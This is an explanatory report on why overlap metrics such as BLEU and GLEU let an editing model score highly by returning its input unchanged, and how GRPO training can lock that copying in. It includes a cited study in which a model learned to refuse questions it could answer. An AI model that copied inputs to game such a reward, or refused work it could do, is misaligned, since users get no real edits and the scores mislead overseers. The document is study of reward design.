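# Copying the input as a high-scoring strategy under text-overlap rewards

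## Editing tasks, overlap scores and rewards

In natural language processing, a text editing program takes an existing passage, called the source or input, and returns a changed version of it. Such programs correct grammar, simplify or paraphrase text, or repair machine translations. Developers usually judge them by counting the words and phrases that the output shares with a reference, a version that a person wrote. The same count can serve as a reward, the number that a training algorithm tries to raise, and is then called an overlap reward. Because the source often already shares most of its wording with the reference, a model can earn a high reward by returning the source unchanged.

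### The four tasks

Grammatical error correction turns a faulty sentence into an acceptable one. In an example that Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2023) made up for their survey, *Grammatical Error Correction*, "I like kiss you" becomes "I like kissing you". Despite its name, the task also covers spelling, punctuation and word choice. Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, describe two groups of users: native speakers who want clearer professional prose, and language learners who want feedback on their mistakes.

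Most of the corpora that researchers use for grammar correction contain minimal corrections, in which annotators change only what grammar requires. Some researchers prefer fluent corrections, which also replace wording that is grammatical but unnatural. Bryant and colleagues illustrate both with a learner's sentence, "I want explain to you some interesting part from my experience." The minimal correction, "I want to explain to you some interesting parts of my experience," keeps 9 of the learner's 11 words. The fluent one replaces "explain to you" with "tell you about" and still keeps 8.

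Text simplification rewrites a text in simpler words and grammar while preserving its meaning. For example, "The committee subsequently ratified the agreement" might become "The committee then approved the agreement". The taxonomy in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) treats simplification as paraphrasing with the added constraint that the result be easier to read.

Paraphrasing in general has no such constraint. It expresses the same meaning in other words, as when "The shop closes at six every evening" becomes "Every evening the shop shuts at six". Names, numbers and technical terms may well stay the same, but the purpose is to change the wording, so a copy fails even though it preserves the meaning.

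Post-editing means correcting a draft produced by a machine translation system. In an example from Arabic in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006), the draft contained "the situation of the matter is linked to the dead bodies", and the edited version has "the matter is linked to the condition of the dead bodies". An automatic post-editor usually receives the foreign sentence as well as the draft. *QuickEdit* (2017), for instance, describes a model that takes both as input, with the words to delete marked in the draft. Translation researchers call the foreign sentence the source, but in this report "source" means the draft, because that is the text the model has to change.

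In all four tasks, much of the source may correctly stay unchanged. In *Text Generation with Text-Editing Models*, Malmi, Dong and colleagues (2022) survey models that predict edit operations on the source instead of writing the output from scratch. They treat the average overlap between source and target as a key criterion for deciding whether such a model suits a task. The model can reuse more of the input when the overlap is higher.

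A good grammar corrector copies most of the words it receives, and it should copy an error-free sentence in full. Copying is a fault only when the copied words needed to change. This makes a reward harder to design, because a flat penalty on resemblance to the source would also penalize a corrector for leaving correct text alone.

### Scoring an output against a reference

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. The phrase "every report must" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram. Most metrics also treat punctuation marks as words, and each word or punctuation mark is usually called a token.

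The best-known overlap metric is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed for machine translation in *BLEU* (2002). It mainly measures precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Plain precision can give a useless output a perfect score. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", the output "the the the the the the the" has a plain precision of 7/7, because all seven words occur in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the counts, so that an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the precision drops to 2/7.

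For a set of outputs, the clipped precision for n-grams of length *n* is

$$p_n = \frac{\text{clipped count of matching } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the outputs}}.$$

BLEU computes this for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and takes the geometric mean of the four results. Precision alone would favour very short outputs (the two words "of the" can score perfectly), so BLEU multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, BP. With *c* for the length of the output and *r* for the length of the reference, the whole formula is

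$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r. \end{cases}$$

If there are several references, *r* is the length of the one closest in length to the output. The score runs from 0 to 1, though many people multiply it by 100.

The longer n-grams are meant to capture word order and fluency. Papineni and colleagues compare a good and a bad English translation of one Chinese sentence against three references. The good one matches on 17 of its 18 words and 10 of its 17 two-word runs, while the bad one matches on 8 of its 14 words but only 1 of its 13 two-word runs.

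The overlap formula does not use the source text. This hardly matters for translation from Chinese to English, because a system that returned the Chinese sentence would share almost nothing with the English reference. In editing tasks, the source and the reference are in the same language, so a system that returns the source unchanged can score well.

A second limitation comes from the scale on which people apply the metric. Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for averages over a whole test set, and they warn that scores on single sentences will often differ from human judgments. One reason is the geometric mean, which is zero whenever any one of the four precisions is zero. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, go as far as to call sentence-level BLEU potentially meaningless for this reason. A training reward normally has to score one output at a time, so it uses BLEU in just the setting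 for which its designers did not build it. (Software for sentence-level BLEU often adds a small amount to the counts to avoid the zeros.)

Absolute BLEU scores also depend on the number of references. In the original BLEU experiments, the same translations by one human translator scored 0.3468 against four references but 0.2571 against two, because there were fewer chances to match. Comparing a BLEU score of 0.8 on a grammar-correction set with one of 0.3 on a translation set therefore reveals very little about which system did its job better.

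Three other metrics come up often. ROUGE, a family of scores from summarization research, emphasizes recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also appear in the output. One variant counts words that appear in the same order instead of n-grams. METEOR, Banerjee and Lavie's metric, matches words in the output and reference one to one by exact form, stem or synonym. It combines precision and recall, giving recall most of the weight, and reduces the score by up to half when the matches are scattered. TER, or translation edit rate, is the smallest number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the reference's length, so lower is better. Each edit inserts, deletes or substitutes a word, or shifts a run of words.

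These metrics, too, compare the output with the reference and ignore the source. They can also give a good output a poor score because it differs from the reference, a weakness unrelated to copying. Snover and colleagues describe a fluent translation that has the reference's meaning except for one missing word, "American". It begins "this week the Saudis denied" where the reference has "Saudi Arabia denied this week". TER counts four edits against a 13-word reference, an error rate of 31%, and BLEU gives the translation only 32.3%.

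Grammar correction has the same problem on a smaller scale. "I like to kiss you" and "I like kissing you" are equally good corrections, but Bryant and colleagues note that few corpora record more than one possibility, so test scores often underestimate how well systems perform. Qiu and colleagues mention two Chinese exceptions, YACLC and MuCGEC, whose creators collected multiple corrections for this reason.

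### Training on the score

Supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary way to adapt a language model, trains it to reproduce fixed correct answers. Reinforcement fine-tuning uses scores instead. For each prompt in the dataset, the training program samples several outputs from the model, and a grader, a scoring function supplied by the developer, gives each output a number. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats the cycle over the dataset. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a hosted service that does this, and the ready-made graders listed on its *Graders* page include BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE. OpenAI is winding the service down, and remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page, but developers can use the method without OpenAI's service.

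What counts as a high score? In group-relative training, the answer depends on the other outputs for the same prompt. The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group as its yardstick. If the model produces *G* outputs for a prompt, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, then output *i* has the advantage

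$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. (A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.) In the DeepSeekMath experiments a group had 64 outputs.

Suppose four outputs earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 would give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean removes the level of the rewards and dividing by the standard deviation removes their spread.

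Under GRPO, a copy with a reward of 0.85 gets a negative advantage if the other outputs in its group average 0.9. But a copy that scores slightly above the group's average can receive a large advantage when the rewards lie close together, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation. This will often happen in editing tasks, where the outputs differ by only a word or two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this extra weight on low-variation prompts as a known bias of GRPO. Some researchers avoid it by removing the standard deviation from the formula, but this weakens the signal from prompts on which only a few outputs succeed.

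If every output in the group is a copy, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero; *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) mentions this constant.) The model then learns nothing from the prompt, however bad the copy is. A model that has settled into copying may therefore keep doing so even under a reward that ranks corrections higher, because it no longer produces any corrections to reward.

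### An example sentence

One sentence with one error is enough to show most of what follows. The source is:

> After the long meeting , our manager have decided that every report must reach his desk before Friday noon .

The input sentence has 20 tokens, counting the comma and the full stop, and no token occurs twice, so clipping never applies. The eighth token, "have", is wrong because "manager" is singular and needs "has". The only reference is the same sentence with "has" in place of "have". Here are four outputs that a model might produce.

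| Output | Token 8 | Token 14 | Repairs the error? | Same as the reference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy | have | reach | no | no |
| Matching correction | has | reach | yes | yes |
| Valid but unmatched correction | had | reach | yes | no |
| Misplaced edit | have | arrive | no | no |

The annotator chose "has", but "Our manager had decided" is also grammatical, and it may be what the writer meant if the sentence comes from a story told in the past tense. The misplaced edit is worse than no edit because it leaves the original error and adds a new one ("arrive his desk"). A careful human grader who knew only this sentence would probably accept both corrections, then rank the copy below them and the misplaced edit last.

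Suppose these four outputs make up one GRPO group. GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so the correct words in a low-scoring output receive the same negative push as the wrong ones. However, all four outputs begin with the same seven tokens, and the four advantages add up to zero, so the pushes on those tokens cancel if the outputs are equally long. The pushes don't cancel at the eighth token, where two outputs have "have", one has "has" and one has "had". The push on "have" is the sum of the advantages of the copy and the misplaced edit, so the update makes the error more likely whenever those two outputs have a higher total reward than the two corrections.

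## Why an unchanged input scores high and when it beats a correction

One wrong word leaves most of a sentence's n-grams intact. A sentence of *L* tokens has *L* − *n* + 1 n-grams of length *n*, and a word well inside the sentence belongs to only *n* of them. In the example, the copy has "have" where the reference has "has", so its precision is 19/20 for single words, 17/19 for two-word runs, 15/18 for three-word runs and 13/17 for four-word runs. The copy and the reference are equally long, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU is about 0.858.

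If the wrong word stands at least three tokens from either end, most of the factors cancel and the copy's score depends only on the length:

$$\text{BLEU}_{\text{copy}} = \left(\frac{(L-5)(L-7)}{L(L-2)}\right)^{1/4}.$$

This gives 0.50 for a sentence of 8 tokens, 0.66 for 10, 0.86 for 20 and 0.93 for 40. A copy of a 7-token sentence with the middle token wrong scores zero, because every four-token run contains the error. A wrong first word belongs to only one n-gram of each length, so a copy of a 20-token sentence with that error scores 0.946 rather than 0.86. Copying therefore scores highest in long sentences with few errors, especially when the errors are near the edges.

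### What an edit can win or lose

The table gives BLEU scores for the four outputs from the example and for a freer correction: "After the long meeting , our manager decided that every report must be on his desk before Friday noon ."

| Output | Matching 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-grams | BLEU | Difference from the copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy ("have") | 19/20, 17/19, 15/18, 13/17 | 0.858 | 0 |
| Matching correction ("has") | 20/20, 19/19, 18/18, 17/17 | 1.000 | +0.142 |
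| Valid but unmatched correction ("had") | 19/20, 17/19, 15/18, 13/17 | 0.858 | 0 |
| Misplaced edit ("have", "arrive") | 18/20, 15/19, 12/18, 9/17 | 0.708 | −0.150 |
| Freer correction | 18/20, 15/19, 12/18, 9/17 | 0.708 | −0.150 |

BLEU scores "had" and "have" the same because neither word is in the reference. The ungrammatical "having" would also score 0.858. So once a model has found the faulty word, replacing it with another single word may raise the score by 0.142 and cannot lower it. GLEU, a metric designed for grammar correction, distinguishes "had" from "have" by also using the source.

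The scores drop because the outputs change words that the reference keeps, and BLEU penalizes those changes whether they are good or bad. The freer correction is a good sentence, yet it gets the same score as the output that leaves the error in place and adds the ungrammatical "arrive his desk".

Let *m* be the probability that an attempt matches the reference and *w* the probability that it scores 0.708, for either reason. The remaining attempts score the same as the copy. On average, an attempt changes the score by 0.142*m* − 0.150*w* relative to copying, so attempting a correction beats copying only if *m* is more than about 1.06 times *w*. Suppose that out of ten attempts, three say "has", three say "had" and four are freer corrections. All ten are valid, but their average BLEU is 0.840, while a model that never corrects anything gets 0.858.

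### Choshen and Abend's condition

Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, derived a more general break-even rule. They consider a system that suspects a phrase of being ungrammatical and must either submit its best correction or leave the phrase alone. It gets a reward if the result is in the reference set and nothing otherwise. The choice depends on three probabilities:

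- $p_{\text{detect}}$ is the probability that the phrase really is an error.
- $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability that the system's correction is valid. This includes being right that there was an error, so it cannot exceed $p_{\text{detect}}$.
- $p_{\text{coverage}}$ is the probability that a valid correction is among the references at hand.

Leaving the phrase alone pays off if it was fine to begin with, which has probability $1 - p_{\text{detect}}$. A correction pays off if it is valid and also happens to be in the reference set. The system does better by not editing when

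$$p_{\text{correct}} \cdot p_{\text{coverage}} < 1 - p_{\text{detect}}.$$

Suppose a system is 80% sure that a phrase contains an error and has a 60% chance of producing a valid correction. Editing is better for the reader, because it gives acceptable text 60% of the time, while leaving the phrase alone does so only 20% of the time. But if the references cover 30% of valid corrections, editing is rewarded with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, compared with 0.20 for leaving the phrase alone. Editing has the higher expected reward only if the references cover more than one third of valid corrections.

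If the system is certain that the phrase is wrong, the right-hand side is zero, so attempting a correction is never worse than leaving the phrase alone. The reward discourages editing only when the system is unsure about the error and the references cover few of the valid corrections.

Many grammar metrics weight precision above recall, which means that they punish a wrong correction more than a missed one. For these, Choshen and Abend subtract a penalty. With α for the ratio of the penalty for a wrong correction to the reward for a valid one, the condition becomes

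$$p_{\text{correct}}\, p_{\text{coverage}} - \alpha\,(1 - p_{\text{correct}}\, p_{\text{coverage}}) < 1 - p_{\text{detect}}.$$

If coverage in the numerical case rises to 50%, the edit now wins without a penalty, with an expected value of 0.30 against 0.20 for copying. With a penalty of α = 0.5, the edit's expected value drops to 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05, and coverage would have to reach about 78% to make editing worthwhile. Being certain that the input contains an error is also no longer enough to justify an edit, because the chance of a match must then be at least α/(1 + α), or one third.

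### Do the assumptions hold for a graded score?

The condition treats the reward as all or nothing, whereas BLEU gives partial credit. For replacing a single word, this turns out to make no difference. Suppose the suspect word is the only possible error in the 20-token sentence. If it is wrong, a matching replacement raises BLEU from 0.858 to 1 and any other replacement leaves it at 0.858. If the word is right and the reference keeps it, the copy scores 1 and a replacement lowers that to 0.858. The expected gain from editing is therefore

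$$0.142 \times \big(p_{\text{correct}}\, p_{\text{coverage}} - (1 - p_{\text{detect}})\big),$$

which is negative in exactly the cases that Choshen and Abend describe. Most of BLEU's partial credit goes to the 19 other words, which the model keeps either way.

The simple condition is too favorable to editing when changes are longer. A correction that changes several words and doesn't match the reference scores lower than the copy, as the freer correction did, so BLEU acts as if it had a penalty α that grows with the size of the rewrite.

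This analysis also simplifies by assuming that the system decides about one phrase at a time. Under exact matching, a sentence with three errors earns a reward only if all three corrections match the annotator's. If each correction independently has a 50% chance of matching, all three match one time in eight. BLEU gives partial credit. If a 20-token sentence has two well-separated errors, the copy scores 0.708, and fixing one error the way the annotator did raises the score to 0.858.

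The condition also assumes that correct phrases stay the same in the references. Annotators who rewrote for fluency often changed correct phrases too, and copying then scores less than $1 - p_{\text{detect}}$.

A different kind of partial credit can shift the break-even. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *VAA-CSEC*, trained a model to correct errors of meaning in Chinese with a reward built from three edit distances: source to reference ($d_{sr}$), source to output ($d_{sp}$) and output to reference ($d_{pr}$). The number of useful edits is

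$$u = \frac{d_{sr} + d_{sp} - d_{pr}}{2}.$$

An exact match earns 3.4 and an output with no useful edits earns 0. For outputs in between, the reward is twice an F-score computed from *u*, minus a deduction if the output changes more than the reference does. In the English example, scored by word, "has" earns 3.4, "had" earns 1.0 and the copy earns 0. A one-word attempt in the right place now beats copying even when it doesn't match the reference. But the ungrammatical "having" also earns 1.0, and the freer correction earns about −1.2 because it makes three changes where the reference makes one.

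Han and colleagues also specify a negative reward for outputs that move away from the reference, where *u* is below zero. With an ordinary edit distance, *u* can never be negative, because the distance from output to reference is at most the distance from input to output plus the distance from input to reference. The misplaced edit therefore earns 0, the same as the copy.

### How many valid corrections a sentence has

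Everything so far depends on coverage, which Choshen and Abend measured. They took 52 sentences of at most 15 words from essays by learners of English and collected 50 corrections of each from crowdworkers, asking them to fix errors and leave style alone. One of the most varied cases was "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease." The 50 workers produced 44 different corrections, including "Relatives may also be more prone to similar diseases."

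From the frequencies, they estimated how many corrections they had not yet seen, using an algorithm built to count undiscovered gene variants. This gave an average of 1,351 valid corrections per sentence. The shape of the distribution matters more than this figure, which is uncertain because it extrapolates from 50 samples and because other annotators accepted only 78% of the rarest corrections.

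| Corrections that at least this share of annotators would choose | Average number per sentence | Share of all corrections they account for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.35 | 37% |
| 1% | 8.72 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 74.34 | 75% |
| Any | 1,351.24 | 100% |

Extra references help slowly because the first few tend to cover the one or two popular corrections, and each new reference after that adds a correction that hardly anyone else would write. Choshen and Abend simulated a perfect corrector, one that always makes a valid correction and picks it the way a human annotator would. With 20 references, its output exactly matched one of them only about half the time, and adding one more reference raised that rate by 0.4 percentage points.

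Most grammar-correction datasets have only one or two reference corrections per sentence. To get around this shortage, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JELV*, trained a classifier to judge whether edits that match no reference are valid. About 85% of the edits it accepted were valid.

### Do systems respond by editing less?

With two references, Choshen and Abend's simulated perfect corrector scored 0.42 on F0.5, a measure that compares a system's edits with the annotators' and weights precision more than recall. Two real systems from 2016 scored higher. The comparison is not exact, because the simulation used short sentences and the real systems were scored on the whole test set. Even so, those systems almost certainly did not correct English better than people do.

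An imperfect system can outscore a perfect one by correcting only errors that have one or two plausible repairs. For each error type, Choshen and Abend divided the number of corrections the systems made, right or wrong, by the number the annotators made. The ratio was 0.96 for singular and plural nouns and 0.64 for subject-verb agreement (the "have" error in the example), but 0.33 for prepositions and 0.15 for the choice of verb. The systems also edited far less overall. The annotator changed six words in 36 of the sentences, while no system did so in more than five.

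These counts do not show that the metric caused the restraint. Choosing the right verb is hard, and a weak system might avoid it under any metric. A reranking experiment by Choshen and Abend comes closer to isolating the cause. They took one system's 100 best candidates for each sentence and picked whichever scored highest against the references. As they added references, up to ten, the winning candidates contained more changes. The system and its candidates stayed the same, so the extra edits must have come from the references covering more valid corrections. In the same test on a neural text simplifier, with a different metric, the number of unchanged sentences fell from 50 with one reference to 29 with eight. Both experiments only selected among finished outputs, and neither trained a system on the metric.

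Han and colleagues describe today's language models as prone to rewriting whole sentences that needed one small fix. If anything, this habit makes the incentive to copy more relevant, because a model that starts out rewriting freely will often score lower than an unchanged copy would.

In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested how often metrics match human preferences between a correction from a system that rewrites and one from a traditional system. ERRANT, a standard metric that counts matching edits, matched the judges' edit-level preferences in only 39.8% of these pairs. The researchers' own model, trained to judge corrections without references, matched them in 73.3%. *LangMark* (2025) reports a similar problem in post-editing, where scores can favour a model that makes a few accurate edits over one that finds more problems but fixes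 them differently from the human editor.

### When the other outputs are copies

Under group-relative training, the value of an edit also depends on the other outputs in the group. In a group of three copies and one freer correction, GRPO gives each copy an advantage of +0.58 and the correction −1.73, so training makes the copies more likely and the only output that fixed the sentence less likely. If the fourth output had said "has", the signs would be reversed.

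If one output in a group of *G* earns a different reward from the rest, and the rest all earn the same reward, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$ or $-\sqrt{G-1}$, however small the difference. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* for models that may refuse to answer, and the same algebra applies to copies. When edits are rare, the gain of 0.142 and the loss of 0.150 therefore produce advantages of equal size. Editing becomes more common only if more edits score above the copy than below it, so doubling the penalty for harmful edits has no effect in this situation.

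Subtracting the copy's score from every reward does not help either. A copy then earns zero and only improvements earn a positive reward, but the subtracted score is the same for every output in the group, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two forms of the reward are equivalent for post-editing.

A group of nothing but copies gives no training signal, and adding valid but unmatched corrections like "had" does not change that, because they score the same as the copy. If a model produces an output with a different score once in 100 samples, a group of 8 has a 92% chance of giving no signal, and a group of 64 has a 53% chance. For a reward with two possible values, one of which has probability *p*, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) puts the expected number of samples needed to see both at $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, which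 is about 100 for *p* = 0.01 and 1,000 for *p* = 0.001.

Explicit penalties for copying have the same limit. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, deduct 0.5 from the reward for an exact copy unless the reference is itself a copy. This puts copies at a disadvantage when the group contains other outputs. If every output in the group is a copy, they all take the same deduction and the advantages are still zero.

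A common response is to discard groups with equal rewards and keep sampling until there are enough groups with differing rewards, as *DAPO* (2025), a training method based on GRPO, does. This avoids empty updates, but Che and colleagues prove that it does not change the average push per sampled output, so if training favors copies over edits on average, it still does after filtering.

A short proof in *ExTra* (2026) confirms that the penalty for drifting from the earlier model remains active when the rewards are equal. This penalty could in principle pull a model back towards editing if the earlier model edited more, but Che and colleagues find that this pull also fades. In their analysis, the model first chooses whether to answer or refuse. The effects of the reward and the penalty are both proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of answering, so both vanish as *p* approaches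 zero.

This explanation of why copying persists under an overlap reward is a deduction from how the algorithm works, not an experimental finding. The closest measurements come from Che and colleagues, who studied refusal rather than copying as the safe choice. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Right answers earned a reward, wrong answers a penalty, and refusals zero. The mixture was hard enough that answering every question lost points on average.

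Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 on 500 separate questions it could answer well. When the researchers forced it to answer them, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering, so losses on hard questions had taught it not to answer easy ones. The equivalent in editing would be a model that stops fixing agreement errors it could easily repair because it loses points on word choice.

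A larger 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering but recovered after more than 6,000 steps, so the trap isn't always permanent. The analogy is also limited because refusing was a single decision at the first token, whereas a model that mostly copies can still change one word anywhere in the sentence. It therefore has many more chances to find a useful edit.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce copying if enough edits score higher than the copy. In *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite sentences so that a translation system would handle them better. After supervised fine-tuning, two of these models returned the input unchanged in 90% and 76% of cases, even though unchanged targets made up only 10% and 14% of their training data. After reinforcement learning, the rates fell to 6% and 8%.

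Lyu and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because a copy earned zero reward. But their algorithm, DAPO, compares outputs within a group, so the zero itself cannot have mattered. More likely, it happened because their reward measured the quality of the resulting translation rather than overlap with a reference rewrite, so a good rewrite could score above the copy whatever its wording. The reinforcement learning also started from the original model, not from the ones that had already learned to copy, so the experiment did not test whether it could have corrected a model that returned 90% of its inputs unchanged.

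## How GLEU lowers the score of uncorrected text

GLEU is a variant of BLEU for grammar correction that compares the output with the source as well as with the reference. Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Ground Truth for Grammatical Error Correction Metrics* after finding that existing metrics ranked correction systems very differently from human judges.

### Human judges and the unedited source

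Napoles and colleagues took the outputs of 12 systems from CoNLL-2014, a competition to correct essays by students writing in English as a second language, and added the unedited source and a human correction as two more entries. For each sentence, three native English speakers saw the source and a reference correction, then ranked four randomly chosen entries from best to worst, with ties allowed. The researchers used a statistical rating method to combine the resulting 28,146 pairwise judgments into a single ranking. The judges agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.81 between their individual scores for the systems.

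The judges ranked the human correction first. Among the other 13 entries, they ranked the uncorrected source fifth, ahead of eight of the 12 systems. BLEU ranked the source second and the judges' favorite system 11th. Three systems took first, third and fourth place under BLEU. *n-gram F-score for Evaluating Grammatical Error Correction* (Koyama, Nagata and colleagues, 2024) identifies them as the systems that changed the source least. BLEU's scores had a correlation of −0.125 with the human scores, so entries with higher BLEU scores tended to get slightly lower scores from the judges.

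Metrics designed for grammar correction also ranked the uncorrected source inaccurately. MaxMatch, the standard at the time, compares a system's edits with the annotators' edits, so the source, which has none, scores zero and comes last. I-measure was meant to show whether an output improves on the source, but it ranked the source second. The correlation with human scores was 0.358 for MaxMatch and −0.051 for I-measure.

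### The 2015 formula

GLEU (2015) keeps BLEU's geometric mean and brevity penalty and changes only the precision. It adds a bonus for n-grams that are in the reference but not in the source, because producing one usually means making a correction. It also subtracts a penalty for n-grams that are in the source but not in the reference, because these are usually errors that the system left in place. With *C* for the output, *S* for the source, *R* for the reference and *g* for an n-gram of length *n*, the precision is

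$$p'_n = \frac{\sum_{g \in C}\big[\text{count}_R(g) + \text{count}_{R\setminus S}(g) - \lambda\,\text{count}_{S\setminus R}(g)\big]}{\sum_{g \in S}\text{count}_S(g) + \sum_{g \in R\setminus S}\text{count}_{R\setminus S}(g)}.$$

Here $R \setminus S$ means the n-grams found in the reference but not in the source, $S \setminus R$ means the reverse, and λ sets the size of the penalty. (The paper sums the first part of the denominator over a set that it doesn't define. Summing over the source, as above, gives the matching correction in the "has" example a score of exactly 1. The metric's code repository, published under the account name cnap, also lists an error in the denominator, corrected in March 2016.)

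Napoles and colleagues tried two values of λ. At 0.1, GLEU had a correlation of 0.200 with the human scores and ranked the source last. At 0, the correlation rose to 0.542 and the source ranked fifth, as it had with the judges. So the version that agreed better with the judges had no penalty for uncorrected errors, and improved on BLEU only by giving extra credit for corrections that matched the references.

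With λ = 0, the example sentence is scored with the bonus but no penalty. The correction "has" scores 1, the copy ("have") and the unmatched correction "had" both score 0.754, and the misplaced edit and the freer correction both score 0.622. A match now gains 0.246 over the copy, compared with 0.142 under BLEU, while the two lowest-scoring outputs lose 0.132 instead of 0.150. Attempting a correction therefore breaks even with about half as many matches for each such loss. But "had" still scores no higher than the copy until the penalty is added. At λ = 0.1, the copy drops to 0.742 while "had" stays at 0.754.

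### The 2016 revision

The weight λ needed retuning whenever the number of references changed. Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2016) explain in *GLEU Without Tuning* that each added reference brings in more n-grams, some of which also occur in the source. Fewer source n-grams then count as errors, so the penalty shrinks and λ has to increase to compensate.

Their revised metric, GLEU+ (2016), has no λ. The precision is the number of matching n-grams minus the number of n-grams that the output shares with the source beyond those it shares with the reference, all divided by the number of n-grams in the output:

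$$p^*_n = \frac{\sum_{g \in C \cap R} \text{count}_{C,R}(g) - \sum_{g \in C \cap S} \max\big[0,\ \text{count}_{C,S}(g) - \text{count}_{C,R}(g)\big]}{\sum_{g \in C} \text{count}_C(g)}.$$

Here $\text{count}_{C,R}(g)$ is the smaller of *g*'s counts in *C* and *R*, and $\text{count}_{C,S}(g)$ is the same for *C* and *S*. Koyama and colleagues rewrite the numerator as correct insertions, plus words and phrases correctly kept, minus errors left in.

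The revision drops the bonus and keeps the penalty at full strength, although the 2015 experiment had favored the bonus and no penalty. The two versions still correlated about equally well with the human scores, at 0.549 for GLEU+ and 0.542 for the old version at λ = 0. GLEU+ had a lower rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the systems, at 0.401 against 0.555 for the old version and 0.429 for MaxMatch. GLEU+ ranked the source 11th. Napoles and colleagues recommend GLEU+ over the original in all cases. From here on, "GLEU" without a year means GLEU+.

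### Where does the source belong?

By the 2015 judgments, GLEU ranks the source too low, placing it 11th when people placed it fifth. But Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and Gillian independently collected rankings of the same 13 entries that year for *Human Evaluation of Grammatical Error Correction Systems* (2015), using eight native speakers with backgrounds in linguistics. In their results, the unedited source came 11th by one method of combining the judgments and 10th by another.

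The two studies differed in several ways. Grundkiewicz and colleagues didn't show their judges a reference, and they highlighted the words that each system had changed. They also favored sentences on which the systems disagreed, which probably contain more errors than average and so would put an unedited entry at a disadvantage. Their judges agreed only weakly with one another. It is therefore hard to say exactly how low a copy should score, but both studies place it well below the second place that BLEU gave it.

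The published correlations have another problem. *A Reassessment of Reference-Based Grammatical Error Correction Metrics* (Chollampatt and Ng, 2018) reports that the GLEU code had the two lengths in the brevity penalty swapped until June 2017. Chollampatt and Ng recomputed the results with corrected code and the judgments of Grundkiewicz and colleagues. GLEU then correlated with the human scores at 0.691 and MaxMatch at 0.623, but the difference was not statistically significant. On rank correlation, MaxMatch was higher, at 0.687 to GLEU's 0.407. GLEU's 0.691 also depended heavily on one very poor system, and fell to 0.500 without it. GLEU therefore has no clear advantage over MaxMatch for ranking systems, though it does better than BLEU, which Koyama and colleagues report correlates negatively with these judgments.

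A training reward compares several outputs for the same sentence rather than ranking systems, so the relevant figure is how often the metric gives the higher score to the output a human judge prefers. On SEEDA, a newer set of judgments that covers mostly neural systems, Ryu and colleagues find that GLEU matches about 66% of human preferences, compared with 50% for guessing. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025) report 67% in *GEC-METRICS*.

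The same two papers report very different results for how well GLEU ranks whole systems on SEEDA. Goto and colleagues report correlations of 0.89 and 0.91 for SEEDA's two types of judgment. Ryu and colleagues report 0.24 and 0.22, although they ran the metric with Goto and colleagues' software. Koyama and colleagues report 0.87 and 0.89, close to the higher pair.

### The example step by step

In the copy of the example sentence, 19 of the 20 words are in the reference. The remaining word, "have", is in the source but not in the reference, so GLEU subtracts one and the precision is 18/20. Of the 19 two-word runs, 17 match. The other two, "manager have" and "have decided", are left over from the source, which leaves 15/19. Three three-word runs and four four-word runs contain the error, so those precisions fall from 15/18 to 12/18 and from 13/17 to 9/17. The geometric mean is

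$$\left(\frac{18}{20}\cdot\frac{15}{19}\cdot\frac{12}{18}\cdot\frac{9}{17}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.708,$$

down from 0.858 under BLEU. Each n-gram that contains the uncorrected error now counts twice, once because it fails to match and once because GLEU subtracts it.

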